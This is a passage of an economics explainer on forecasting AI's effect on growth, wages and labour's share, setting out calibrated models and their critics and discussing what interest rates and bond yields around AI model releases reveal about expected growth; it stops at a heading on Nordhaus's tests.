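A fall in labour's share is less certain. The share should fall if automation outpaces investment or if machines become gross substitutes for workers in general. But Growiec and colleagues expect a steep fall only after AI can do all essential tasks. In their model, labour's share stays stable as long as AI remains a tool that complements people, however much AI there is.

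Average wages are a poor early indicator of the transition. They could rise because investment is booming, fall because investors prefer robots to equipment for workers, or barely change while pay in different occupations diverges. Rising wages would not be evidence against a transition, since they also rise in the first years of the baseline AGI scenario. Falling wages would be more informative if output were growing unusually fast, because an ordinary recession lowers output too. Comparing pay in occupations whose work AI can already do with pay in occupations that AI makes more productive may be more useful, since that gap can widen well before the average wage changes direction.

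## Putting numbers on the first years: calibrated models and their critics

The earlier examples use round numbers to show how each mechanism works and are not forecasts. Economists have also calibrated such models, which means choosing the parameters to match real data or published estimates. Three recent models give growth rates for the late 2020s ranging from about 2% to more than 20% a year.

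Jones and Tonetti fit their task model to American data since 1950 and then run it forward. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) traces three possible paths up to 2030. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates the world economy and calculates how much investment in AI would be worthwhile.

| | Jones and Tonetti | Korinek and colleagues | GATE |
|---|---|---|---|
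| Elasticity between tasks | 0.3 | 0.5 | About 0.6 |
| Work that AI can take over | All tasks, including research | Cognitive tasks | All tasks |
| What drives automation | New ideas | An assumed path for each scenario | Computing power and better algorithms |
| Investment | 20% of output | Rises with the return on capital | Whatever maximizes the value of consumption over time |
| Main evidence | US industry data | Published estimates and forecasts | Data on AI development and expert opinion |

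All of these elasticities are below 1, so weak links hold back growth in all three models. The models differ mainly in how fast automation spreads and how much investment comes with it.

### What seventy years of automation imply

Ordinary growth accounting leaves total factor productivity as a single unexplained remainder. Jones and Tonetti divide it into four sources. Productivity can grow because machines get better at their tasks, because people get better at theirs, or because of general improvements such as higher quality. It also grows when work passes from people to machines that are improving faster.

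No statistical agency counts the tasks that machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to list at least 100 essential tasks for each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one in different years. They call this their "heroic measurement". By these estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, so they took over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year.

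At an elasticity of 0.3, concentrating workers on fewer tasks at that pace makes labour about 2.5% more productive every year, slightly more than the measured growth in labour-augmenting technology. People's improvement at their own tasks and all general progress together therefore contributed at most −0.1% a year, and better machines must have supplied the growth. In private business, machines' productivity at a given task rose at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. The gap was at least 9.5 points in the computer industry and 3.2 points in agriculture, the lowest of any sector. If firms had used machines only for the tasks machines already did in 1950, private business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth since then.

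These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's count. If machines took over tasks only half as fast as it estimated, the minimum gap in private business would shrink from 3.6 points to 0.1. The gap also varies with the elasticity, from 2.2 points at 0.1 to 6.2 points at 0.5. The estimates are still changing, too. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti (2026) put the gap at 5 points or more, though they defined it slightly differently. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, attributes about half of past growth to automation. It seems safe to say that machines improve faster than people in most industries, but the gap is "at least 3 points" only if ChatGPT's count is roughly right.

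### Two paths beyond 2020

For their projections, Jones and Tonetti model automation as a result of research. Research uses ordinary output, so automating production also speeds up research. They assume that people get 0.5% better at their tasks each year and that ideas get harder to find as quickly as Bloom and colleagues estimated.

On the slower path, machines keep improving as they have in private business. Output per person grows by 2% a year at first and by only 2.5% in 2075. In 2060, people are 13% richer than if growth had stayed constant.

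Jones and Tonetti try three endings for this path: machines eventually do everything, people keep 3% of tasks forever, or people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it. Growth explodes in the first case and falls to a very low rate in the second. Yet the paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so growth data from the 2020s could not show whether an economy was heading for an explosion or stagnation.

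On the faster path, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Output per person grows by 4.2% in 2020, 6.1% in 2030 and almost 10% in 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. American growth has averaged well below 4% since 2020, so these dates are already out of reach. An economy that joined the path in 2026 would grow by about 5% in 2030 and pass 6% around 2036. These figures come from the March 2026 version of the paper. A July critique, Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), cites 13% growth by 2040 for a "Moore's Law Everywhere" scenario, so Jones and Tonetti have probably raised their fastest path since March.

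The gap between the two paths comes from a single number, Φ, which measures the strength of the feedback between ideas, automation and output. Growth eventually settles down if Φ is below 1 and explodes if it is above 1. Jones and Tonetti show that, approximately,

Φ = (0.5% + 1.43 · x) / 3%

where x is the share of the remaining tasks that machines take over each year, 0.5% is people's own improvement, and 3% is initial output growth, including population growth. At the historical pace, x is 1.7% and Φ is about 1. At the computer industry's pace, x is 4% and Φ is about 2.

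More exactly, the value for the slower path is 0.95, which implies that growth eventually settles at 19% a year. At 0.90 it would settle at 9%. The long-run rate is too sensitive to this value to rely on, but it hardly affects the next few decades because the economy approaches it so slowly. Weak links also delay the faster path. A one-equation approximation with the same feedback explodes after about 23 years, while the full model takes nearly 40.

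### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues look only a few years ahead. They ask what would happen to the economy if AI spread at a given pace, and do not try to predict that pace. They attach no probabilities to their three scenarios, which they call modest, substantial and extreme.

Their model divides workers into cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) and all others, such as electricians and construction workers. AI affects only the cognitive group. Its effect on total factor productivity is approximately

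0.6 · m · d · a

where 0.6 is labour's share of income, m is the share of labour's tasks that AI affects, d is how often people actually use it for those tasks, and a is the cost saving each time. In the substantial scenario, AI affects 30% of tasks by the start of 2030, people use it 40% of the time, and it cuts costs by 0.45 log points, or about 36%. AI then performs 12% of tasks and raises productivity by about 3%.

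Forecasters can put very different numbers into a formula like this. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two 2024 papers that did so, one by Daron Acemoglu and the other by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. According to Jones and Tonetti, Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, while Aghion and Bunel expect 0.7 points.

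How much of the gain goes to workers depends on how easily the economy can add capital. If investors supplied as much as firms wanted at the old return, wages in the substantial scenario would be 5.5% higher than without AI. Korinek and colleagues assume that a 1% rise in the rent on capital increases its supply by only 3%. Capital then becomes scarcer and more expensive, so its owners keep much of the gain and wages rise only 1.9% above their level without AI.

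Unemployment arises as workers move between occupations. AI lowers the demand for cognitive workers and raises the demand for work that complements theirs, but a software engineer may struggle to become an electrician. Firms are also slow to cut wages, so some of the fall in demand leads to layoffs.

In the modest scenario, AI does 4% of tasks by 2030, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). GDP is 1.6% higher than without AI, annual growth is less than half a percentage point higher, and unemployment rises by 0.1 percentage points. In the substantial scenario, which is the middle one, GDP is 8.3% higher. Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected AI to be able to do and how widely people would use it. The median answers imply an outcome close to the substantial scenario.

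In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. GDP is 32% higher than without AI and growing by 15% a year. Labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Cognitive wages are 11.5% lower than they would be without AI, while other wages are 34% higher. Labour's smaller share of the larger GDP is about as much as workers as a group would have earned without AI, so nearly all the extra income goes to the owners of capital.

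This scenario also requires a lot of new capital. For capital to earn 55% of income in an economy a third larger, the model's supply formula implies a capital stock more than 50% larger than without AI. Building the extra capital would cost almost two years of GDP, and nearly all the divergence between the scenarios comes after 2027. The formula describes how much wealth people want to hold at a given return, not how quickly they can build factories and data centres. Korinek and colleagues halve a published estimate of how much wealth responds to the return, to allow for slow adjustment, but that may not be enough here. Growth of 15% by 2030 therefore looks hard to reach even if AI advances as fast as in the scenario.

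Other simplifications make the model understate AI's effects. It leaves out robots, and research in the model speeds up very little. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6% larger than it would be without AI. Korinek and colleagues say this is probably a lower bound, because the model omits some of the ways research and automation speed each other up.

The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published the paper. In *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese translation of a journal article, Jones (2026) discloses that he has been on leave from Stanford as a paid Anthropic employee since June 30, 2026. Readers who worry that the company has an interest in making AI look important can replace its assumptions in the published formulas or in Anthropic's interactive version, *What will our economic future look like?*

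The timing matters more than the exact figures for judging whether a transition has begun. Korinek and colleagues note that AI's small effect on the labour market so far fits both the modest scenario and the very beginning of the extreme one. Korinek told Axios that the next year or two will show how quickly AI's capabilities and use are growing, though other economic shocks could hide the early signs.

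### A model in which investment comes first

In GATE, the pace of automation depends on how much the world spends on AI. This spending goes to chips, data centres and research into better hardware and software, which together determine "effective compute", or computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Some of it is used to train AI systems, which determines what fraction of tasks they can do, and the rest is used to run them, which determines how many digital workers are available. These workers produce output alongside people and ordinary capital, and some of that output is reinvested in AI.

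In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that an imaginary planner who knew how the whole automation process would turn out would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025. That is about 24% of world output and 50 times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners committed to their Stargate project. Workers worldwide earn around $50 trillion a year, so bringing full automation forward by even a year or two could justify huge spending in advance.

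With GATE's default settings, world output grows by 23% in 2027. Growth can exceed 20% once AI can do 30% of tasks, and exceeds 30% once AI can do 50 to 70% of them. Potlogea and Ho themselves consider 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely.

They tried three changes to slow the model down: AI developers receive only part of the benefit of their research, investors are unsure how much work AI will ever be able to do, and displaced workers never find other tasks. The first change hardly affects initial investment, and adding the second lowers it only to about 15% of world output. With all three, output still grows by 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks.

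Nobody invested close to $25 trillion in AI in 2025. Since the planner's spending drives the early growth, GATE's dates cannot be right either. Its estimates of growth at a given level of automation might still be useful, but the model assumes that firms start using AI as soon as it is capable enough, and it leaves out the robots needed for manual work. Some AI researchers instead criticize it as too conservative, because it omits productivity growth outside AI and does not allow software to improve itself rapidly on a fixed stock of chips.

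A calculation by Jones and Tonetti helps explain why their results differ so much from GATE's. They estimate that if cognitive work accounting for a third of GDP became infinitely productive, while the inputs to all other tasks stayed fixed, output would rise by only 18% in total. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.6, close to GATE's, the same formula gives 84%. Spread over five years, that is about 13% growth a year, even before any new investment. The choice of elasticity therefore determines whether the formula predicts a mild boom or double-digit growth, and few economists could settle that choice with present data.

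### Five conditions for double-digit growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) believe that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening, but they think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in advanced economies within 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 to 5% a much more reasonable baseline, although they stress how uncertain such numbers are.

They suggest first estimating how rich people will be, then working out the growth rate that implies. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year. At 16.6% a year, it grows tenfold in 15 years and a hundredfold in 30. If growth starts below the required rate, it must later exceed that rate to reach the same level in the same time. A forecast of sustained double-digit growth is therefore bold, but this arithmetic is little help in judging forecasts for a single year or a short burst.

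Moll and Imas then list five conditions that must all hold for double-digit growth, starting with fast automation across the whole economy. Their argument is a strong objection to such growth by 2030. Even the extreme scenario, with AI doing almost half of cognitive work, reaches 15% only at the end of the period. The objection is weaker over 15 years, because firms would have time to reorganize and robots might improve.

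The second condition is that people keep spending heavily on the things AI makes abundant. GDP growth is roughly the average growth of all goods and services, weighted by spending. If people spend half their money on services that keep growing by 2% a year, everything else must grow by 18% for the total to reach 10%. If those services take 70% of spending, the rest must grow by almost 29%. Jones and Tonetti's faster path includes this shift in spending toward slow-growing services, with an even lower elasticity than the other two models, yet growth still approaches 10% after 20 years. Weak links of this kind can delay double-digit growth considerably, but they do not rule it out if automation is fast enough.

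Third, somebody has to buy the output, and firms have to invest to produce it. The possible shortage of buyers is the demand objection discussed below. The investment objection looks stronger, because the extreme scenario needs so much capital within a few years.

The fourth condition is that AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy too much economic value. Jones argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because breaking one essential link can stop the whole chain. An attack on the financial system, for example, could be very costly. But to cut average growth from 10% to 5% over 15 years, such attacks would have to leave the economy at half the size it would otherwise have reached. Cyberattacks could cause a bad year or a severe crisis, but they are a poor reason to expect growth of 4 to 5% as the normal outcome.

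The fifth is explosive technological progress driven by AI automating research. A temporary boom does not seem to need this. In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15% almost entirely because AI takes over existing work, and faster research adds very little. But automating existing work raises output only until there is none left to automate. Keeping growth in double digits for decades would probably require either much faster research or machines that can build more of themselves without people.

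The argument therefore rests mainly on slow adoption and slow construction, and both are more convincing for the next five years than for the next fifteen. Baseline growth of 4 to 5% would still be more than double the recent American rate, which implies that AI would have a substantial effect.

Moll has also bet on the outcome. Under the terms of *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), his side wins unless US output per person grows by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession does not count. Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against $60,000 from William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. At those odds, the fast-growth side breaks even on average if it has a 20% chance of winning, so its members could have taken the bet while thinking such growth fairly unlikely. The extreme scenario's growth rate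 for 2030 is almost exactly at the bet's threshold.

### Who would buy the output

If machines do most of the work and wages collapse, workers may be unable to buy what the machines produce. Imas examines this objection in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* with the example of an island that has 100 workers and 10 owners of capital. Everyone lives on fish and coconuts, which the workers gather. If machines took over that work, the workers would lose their incomes, and the ten owners could eat only so much. Firms that expected weak sales might stop investing, and the economy could shrink even though it could produce more than ever.

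The usual reply is that when wages fall as a share of output, profits and rents rise as a share. Owners can spend that income on other things, lend it to someone who will, or use it to build more machines, which is also a form of demand. Total spending falls short only if owners want to save more than firms want to invest. Central banks can then lower interest rates, and governments can tax profits and give the money to households. According to JBizNews' *The economist who was terrified of AI just found a rare reason for hope*, Imas takes the danger seriously but thinks a fall in output is unlikely.

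In the extreme scenario, total wages stay close to their level without AI, so workers could buy about as much as before. Owners, firms and governments would have to buy the extra third of output. That seems possible while firms are building data centres and power stations as fast as they can, but more doubtful if investment stops suddenly. People who had lost their jobs would also cut their spending, even if other workers, such as electricians, were earning more.

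In most growth models, more saving also raises growth, because it means more machines. In Jesús Fernández-Villaverde's model, automation leads to annual growth of either 11.7% or 2.2%, depending on how saving responds, as EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* reports. If owners save much of their new income and firms invest it, a falling wage share could speed up growth instead of slowing it.

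Demand is therefore more likely to cause a slump during the transition than to limit growth permanently. None of the three calibrated models allows for this. Korinek and colleagues say that their model leaves out the feedback in which layoffs reduce spending and lower spending causes more layoffs. Their unemployment figures may therefore be too low, especially in the extreme scenario. A recession early in the transition would also be easy to mistake for evidence that AI had failed to deliver.

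### Whether weak-link models make automation too slow

Other critics think the calibrated models are far too cautious. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because automation would happen earlier than in any of Jones and Tonetti's scenarios. Jones's journal article accepts that AI will keep improving fast, yet Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) concludes from it that growth will change little in the medium term.

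*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) gives a more specific reason. Jones and Tonetti fit their model to decades of data from before modern AI, and the model treats ideas about AI like any other ideas, so a better tractor and a better AI system add to the same stock of knowledge. But a tractor cannot design the next tractor or do office work, so the average past idea may be a poor guide to what an idea about AI can automate.

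This criticism seems right about the slower path, which is built to continue past trends. It applies less to the faster path, although that path's pace is taken from the computer industry, where people also did the research. The assumption matters so much because, in the formula for Φ, raising x from 1.7% to 4% is enough to turn slow acceleration into an explosion.

The three scenarios for 2030 can be compared with past automation by the share of labour's remaining tasks that AI takes on each year. In the modest scenario, AI takes on 4% of labour's tasks in about six years, or less than 1% of the remaining tasks a year. In the substantial scenario, the pace is about 2% a year, close to Jones and Tonetti's historical pace for all automation. In the third scenario, AI takes on almost half of cognitive work, which is roughly a quarter of all tasks because cognitive work makes up more than half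 of labour's tasks in the model. Spread evenly, that is about 5% a year, a little faster than in the computer industry, but nearly all of it happens after 2027, when the pace would be closer to 10%. The comparison is loose because AI only assists people with some of these tasks, and the scenarios add AI to whatever automation would have happened anyway.

Some economists think much less automation would be enough. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes a model of several connected sectors in which growth becomes explosive once AI automates 13% of tasks in every sector. In this model, automating a task in hardware research has about ten times the effect of automating one in the production of ordinary goods. The substantial scenario, with 12% of tasks automated, comes close to the 13% threshold, although its tasks are all cognitive. As in the earlier examples,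 it could take decades after an economy crossed such a threshold for growth to look unusual.

The critics' strongest point is therefore about the pace of automation, which past data can't settle. Measuring how much work firms hand over to AI would be more useful than another estimate of the elasticity. If AI took over 4 or 5% of the remaining tasks each year for several years, Jones and Tonetti's slower path would no longer be a sensible guide.

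### Predictions for 2027 to 2030

Jones and Tonetti's growth rates are for US output per person, those of Korinek and colleagues are for US GDP, and GATE's are for world output. Moll and Imas offer a judgement about advanced economies rather than simulating them.

| Model or view | Growth in 2027 | Growth in 2030 | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, historical pace | About 2% | About 2% | Labour's share roughly stable |
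| Jones and Tonetti, computer industry's pace since 2020 | Between 5% and 6% | 6.1% | Income per person 1.4 times its old trend in 2030 |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | About 2% | Under 2.5% | GDP 1.6% higher than without AI in 2030 |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | Slightly above 2% | Single digits | GDP 8.3% higher than without AI in 2030 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | Only beginning to accelerate | 15% | GDP 32% higher, labour's share down from 60% to 45% |
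| GATE, default settings | 23% | Above 30% if AI can do 50 to 70% of tasks by then | AI investment equal to 24% of world output in 2025 |
| GATE, with all three changes | No date given | 12% if AI can do 40% of tasks by then | Initial AI investment still far above actual spending |
| Moll and Imas | Below the later baseline, since growth rises gradually | Heading towards 4 to 5% | Growth above 10% extremely unlikely for 10 to 15 years |

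## Reading interest rates for signs of expected fast growth

GDP, wages and labour's share of income change only once automation has begun to affect the economy. Interest rates could change years earlier, because anyone who buys a 20-year bond has to think about the next 20 years. If investors were confident that growth would speed up sharply in the 2030s, long-term rates should already be unusually high.

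The relevant measure is the real interest rate. The most direct way to measure it is with the yield on inflation-linked government bonds, whose payments rise with prices. The US Treasury has issued such bonds, known as TIPS, since 1997. To get a real rate from ordinary bonds, economists first have to estimate how much inflation investors expect.

### Why faster growth should raise rates

People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. Lenders become scarce, so borrowers have to offer them more. The standard formula, known as the Ramsey rule, is

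r = δ + ηg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. Impatience, δ, is the extra return people want just for waiting, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. At η = 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. With δ = 1% and η = 1, growth of 2% a year implies a real rate of 3%, and growth of 10% implies 11%.

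The other reason is that capital earns more if it needs little labour. Trammell and Korinek point out that investors would not lend for less than they could earn by owning machines, so under full automation the interest rate equals the return on capital. Korinek also subtracts depreciation, which gives r = A − d in the notation of the earlier examples. Capital today yields about 11% a year before depreciation of 5%, so it earns about 6%. If A were 0.5, machines would earn 45%.

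People would probably save more at such a rate than those examples assumed. The economy grew by 5% a year with a fixed saving rate of 20%. But by the Ramsey rule, people with δ = 1% and η = 1 who could earn 45% a year would save until their consumption grew by 44% a year, which would mean investing nearly all output.

Savers can react as soon as they expect faster growth, but the return on capital rises only once the machines exist. Long-term bond yields should respond to both expected growth and expected returns before then. An investor who expects to earn 45% on machines in the late 2030s will want a higher yield today on a bond that ties up money until 2046.

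### How far a long-term yield would move

A moderate chance of fast growth would raise long-term real yields much less than certainty would. Suppose δ = 1%, η = 1 and growth is 2%, so the 20-year real yield is 3.0%. A bond that pays $100 in 20 years, adjusted for inflation, then costs about $55. If everyone knew that growth would jump to 10% after ten years, the same bond would cost about $25 and yield 7.0%. With a 20% chance of the jump, it would cost about $49 and yield about 3.6%.

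Average expected growth over the 20 years rises by 0.8 percentage points in this example, but the yield rises by only 0.6. The bond is worth most to its owner if growth stays slow, so investors give that outcome extra weight.

The table shows the 20-year yield for other probabilities and other events, all starting in year ten. It includes extinction because people who expect to die also have little reason to save.

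| Chance of the event | Growth jumps to 10% | Growth jumps to 30% | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| 20% | 3.6% | 4.0% | 4.1% |
| 50% | 4.6% | 6.2% | 6.5% |

Once an event is extreme enough, its probability matters far more than its size. A 20% chance of any event, however good or bad, can raise this yield by at most about 1.1 points. We also cannot tell from yields whether investors expect a boom or a catastrophe.

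Comparing maturities helps a little in identifying why yields rose. In the example with a 20% chance of 10% growth, the ten-year yield stays at 3.0%, so the whole increase comes from the second decade, when the implied rate is 4.2%. A change in impatience or central bank policy would probably not produce exactly that pattern, but a change in expected government borrowing could.

### The case for using rates as a forecast

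Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) developed this argument in detail in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. They count AI as transformative if it raises world growth above 30% a year or causes human extinction. At δ = 1% and η = 1, growth of 30% would imply a real rate of 31%, which no rich country has come close to.

They show that rates rise with expected growth in several kinds of model, including ones in which people cannot insure against losing income and ones in which the young save for old age. They also identify exceptions. If people care only about how much they consume relative to others, a boom that enriches everyone equally gives them no reason to save less. The prospect of new products could also keep people saving. Someone who expects to be able to buy a cure for ageing in 2040 might save more for it, however rich they expect to be.

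Tyler Cowen has raised related objections on his economics blog, Marginal Revolution. In *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), he argues that economic growth "is not really one thing". In an earlier post, *How will artificial intelligence affect real interest rates?* (2023), he doubts that the owners of capital capture most of the gains from fundamental inventions, and asks whether Gutenberg was a billionaire. The second objection is a good reply to the argument from the return on capital, but not to the argument from saving. If the gains from the printing press went to readers rather than to its inventor, readers still had less reason to save.

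The same post notes that real returns seem to have fallen over the centuries, even though growth has risen. Chow and colleagues reply that lending to governments used to be riskier. Historical rates jump during the Napoleonic Wars, for example, when lenders had good reason to fear default.

To measure the relationship directly, Chow and colleagues combined bond yields with professional forecasts of growth and inflation ten years ahead, using data from up to 89 countries. In the data from inflation-linked bonds, an extra percentage point of expected growth went with a ten-year real rate about 0.6 points higher. In the larger sample, which relies on ordinary bonds and inflation forecasts, the difference was about 0.2 points. They put more trust in a comparison of changes, in which a one-point rise in expected growth went with a rise in rates of 0.2 to 1 points, averaging about 0.5.

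These results support the direction of the effect the theory predicts more than its size. Changes in expected growth explained at most 10% of the variation in changes in rates. An η of about 0.5 would also make yields a weaker signal, because the 20% chance of 10% growth would then raise the 20-year yield by less than 0.4 points. The main regressions also leave out cases in which expected growth changed by more than half a point between surveys, so applying them to a jump of 8 or 28 points extrapolates far beyond the data.

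They use long-term rates because the relationship between growth and real rates can reverse in the short run. When a central bank raises rates to fight inflation, borrowing becomes more expensive and growth slows. Earlier studies, many of which used shorter-term rates, found a weak or even negative relationship.

In the January 2023 blog post that became the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. Halperin made a version of this argument again in March 2026, in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). The 30-year real rate was then 2.75%, the highest in more than 20 years but within its historical range. Halperin took this as evidence against growth of 10% or 30% any time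 soon, but said expectations of 5% growth would be hard to detect.

Even that cautious conclusion depends on how likely investors think explosive growth is. With δ = 1% and η = 1, a 50% chance of 30% growth starting in 20 years would raise the 30-year yield by about 2.1 percentage points, which would be easy to detect. A 10% chance would raise it by 0.3 points. Rates in early 2026 are therefore decent evidence that investors did not think explosive growth likely, but weak evidence that they thought it very unlikely.

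### Bond yields around AI model releases

Changes in yields over a few weeks could be more informative than their level, because slow influences such as an ageing population hardly change in that time. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines US government bonds around major releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025.

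Yields fell, whereas the Ramsey rule predicts that good news about growth raises them. The average decline exceeded 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and yields stayed lower for about six weeks. Most of the fall began 10 to 15 trading days before a model release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access.

To check whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi moved the releases to random trading days within the same year 5,000 times. For windows of 15 trading days on either side of a release, and after a correction for testing many bonds at once, the p-value was 0.04, meaning that chance alone would produce a result this strong about 4% of the time. For windows of 30 days it was 0.13. A second test, which kept the release dates and shifted the bond data in time, gave p-values of 0.08 for the 15-day windows and 0.15 for the 30-day windows.

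They then used Metaculus, a forecasting website, to separate good news about AI progress from bad. The median forecast date for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. Yields fell mainly around the first group, where the p-values on the random-date test were 0.007 and 0.04. They did not change significantly around the other releases.

This split makes coincidence less likely, as does the first version of the study, in which Andrews and Farboodi found falling yields using only releases from 2023 and 2024. But 16 of the 30 release dates are in 2025, and their 30-day windows overlap so much that an average trading day that year fell within about four of them. The regression can separate overlapping effects only by assuming that every release has the same effect. Dropping some sets of two or three dates makes the result statistically insignificant, though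 its direction stays the same. Neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's share price moved much differently around releases than at other times, which is odd if the releases contained important news about AI.

If the effect is real, it is hard to explain with the simplest theory. At η = 2, the fall in yields would mean that each release lowered expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to 1.5 points, or most of normal American growth. Three years of rapid AI progress are unlikely to have convinced investors that growth would nearly stop.

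Alternatively, each release could have reduced the annual chance of extinction or an economy without scarcity by about 0.1 percentage points. That cannot be the whole explanation either, because ordinary bonds became more valuable relative to inflation-linked ones. Either outcome would make both kinds of bond worthless to their owners, so a change in its probability should not affect their relative price.

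A follow-up study, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025), found that yields fell around releases of closed models, which only their developers can run, but rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Investors may expect open models to spread the gains more widely, giving more people a reason to save less, but with so few releases this is only a guess.

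### Why yields could stay low before a boom

Traders may not believe the forecasts. In the earlier example, certainty about 10% growth cuts the price of a 20-year bond from $55 to $25, so a trader who foresaw that growth could make a very large profit by betting against such bonds. But the profit arrives only when other investors change their minds, and until then the trader has to keep paying for the position and could run out of money. A well-informed minority might therefore fail to move yields for years.

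Investors who expect fast growth may also expect the gains to go to someone else. Caleb Maresca models this in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In his model, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. As Andrews and Farboodi explain it, AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets, while the people whose saving determines bond prices gain little or lose wages. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. The return on capital therefore rises sharply, as the theory predicts, without raising the return on government bonds.

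Fear of losing a job can have the same effect. Suppose a worker expects income to rise by 10% next year but sees a 10% chance that it will halve. Average income growth is 4%, so the Ramsey rule with η = 1 gives a real rate of 5%. But extra money would be worth twice as much to the worker if income halved, so the worker would be willing to lend at a real rate of about −0.8%. If many savers were in this position, rates would fall even as the economy grew faster.

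Andrews and Farboodi found that uncertainty about total consumption explains very little of the fall in yields. Fear of job loss could still have contributed by making people save more, since individual incomes can be uncertain even when total consumption is quite predictable. In *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, PIMCO expects this precautionary saving to hold rates down over the medium term, though PIMCO manages bond funds and benefits when investors find bonds attractive. Ricardo Caballero suggests that rich households also help hold rates down, because they save a large share of any gains from AI and have to invest that money.

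Public debt complicates the test further. Faster growth would raise tax revenue and make American government debt safer, so investors might accept a lower yield on it. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth would lower nominal yields by about 0.7 points if markets fully took it into account. Under the Ramsey rule with η = 1, the same extra growth would raise real rates by only 0.1 points.

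Falling yields could be a sign of optimism about AI if the first effect were seven times as large as the second. In that case, the price of insurance against an American default should also have fallen around AI releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in that price. The ratio also applies only to modest growth, because once investors regard the debt as completely safe, faster growth cannot make it safer but can still make people less willing to save.

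The AI investment boom pushes yields up. Halperin thinks that borrowing to build data centres is probably already raising rates, and mentions Meta's bond issue of about $27 billion. Such borrowing shows that some companies expect high profits, not that investors generally expect the whole economy to accelerate. If the boom ended within a few years, it would mainly affect rates for those years, so it should affect the implied rate for the 2040s less than the ten-year yield.

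The investment itself may be a sign of expected growth. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) work backwards from technology companies' spending to the growth that would justify it. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, the AI sector grows from about 3% to 8% of GDP by 2030 in their moderate scenario. Interest rates rise only moderately in their model because people save heavily when they are uncertain about the boom, so high investment is compatible with unremarkable yields. Their growth estimate would be too high if companies were overbuilding to keep up with their rivals.

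### When machines keep getting cheaper

In his 2017 draft, Nordhaus predicts that real interest rates fall as growth accelerates, which contradicts both arguments for rising rates. Trammell and Korinek's summary of the version published in 2021 covers growth, substitution, the capital share and computers' share of the capital stock, but not interest rates. The disagreement still matters because falling prices of capital goods can keep rates low during an investment boom.

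The owner of a machine earns what it produces, minus wear and tear and any fall in its price. Suppose machines build machines, and each yields a return of 16% a year after depreciation, measured in machines. If their price falls by 10% a year relative to consumer goods, the owner's return measured in consumer goods is 6%. A bond that competes with those machines therefore has to pay about 6%, not 16%.

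In the earlier case where only capital goods production is automated, machine prices fell at about this pace while consumption grew by 5% a year. With δ = 1% and η = 1, the Ramsey rule gives the same answer, 1% + 5% = 6%. Saving depends on how fast consumption grows, so investment could make GDP grow very fast while real rates rose by only about 3 points.

However, a steady fall in machine prices lowers the level of interest rates but does not make them keep falling. In the earlier example based on Nordhaus's simulation, capital's share of income rises and output grows slightly faster than the capital stock. Each unit of capital therefore earns about a quarter more after ten years than at the start, if old machines improve along with new ones. For rates to fall while growth accelerated, machine prices would have to drop faster and faster, or savers would have to become more willing to lend.

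## Choosing indicators and setting a threshold for each

Interest rates reflect too many things to judge a transition by them alone. Economists need several indicators, and they must decide in advance what value of each would count as evidence, because at any time some economic series looks unusual. Nordhaus proposed a set of tests in a 2015 draft, revised them in 2017 and published them in 2021. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched its own indicators on June 10, including a tracker that starts from his list.

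### Nordhaus's six tests

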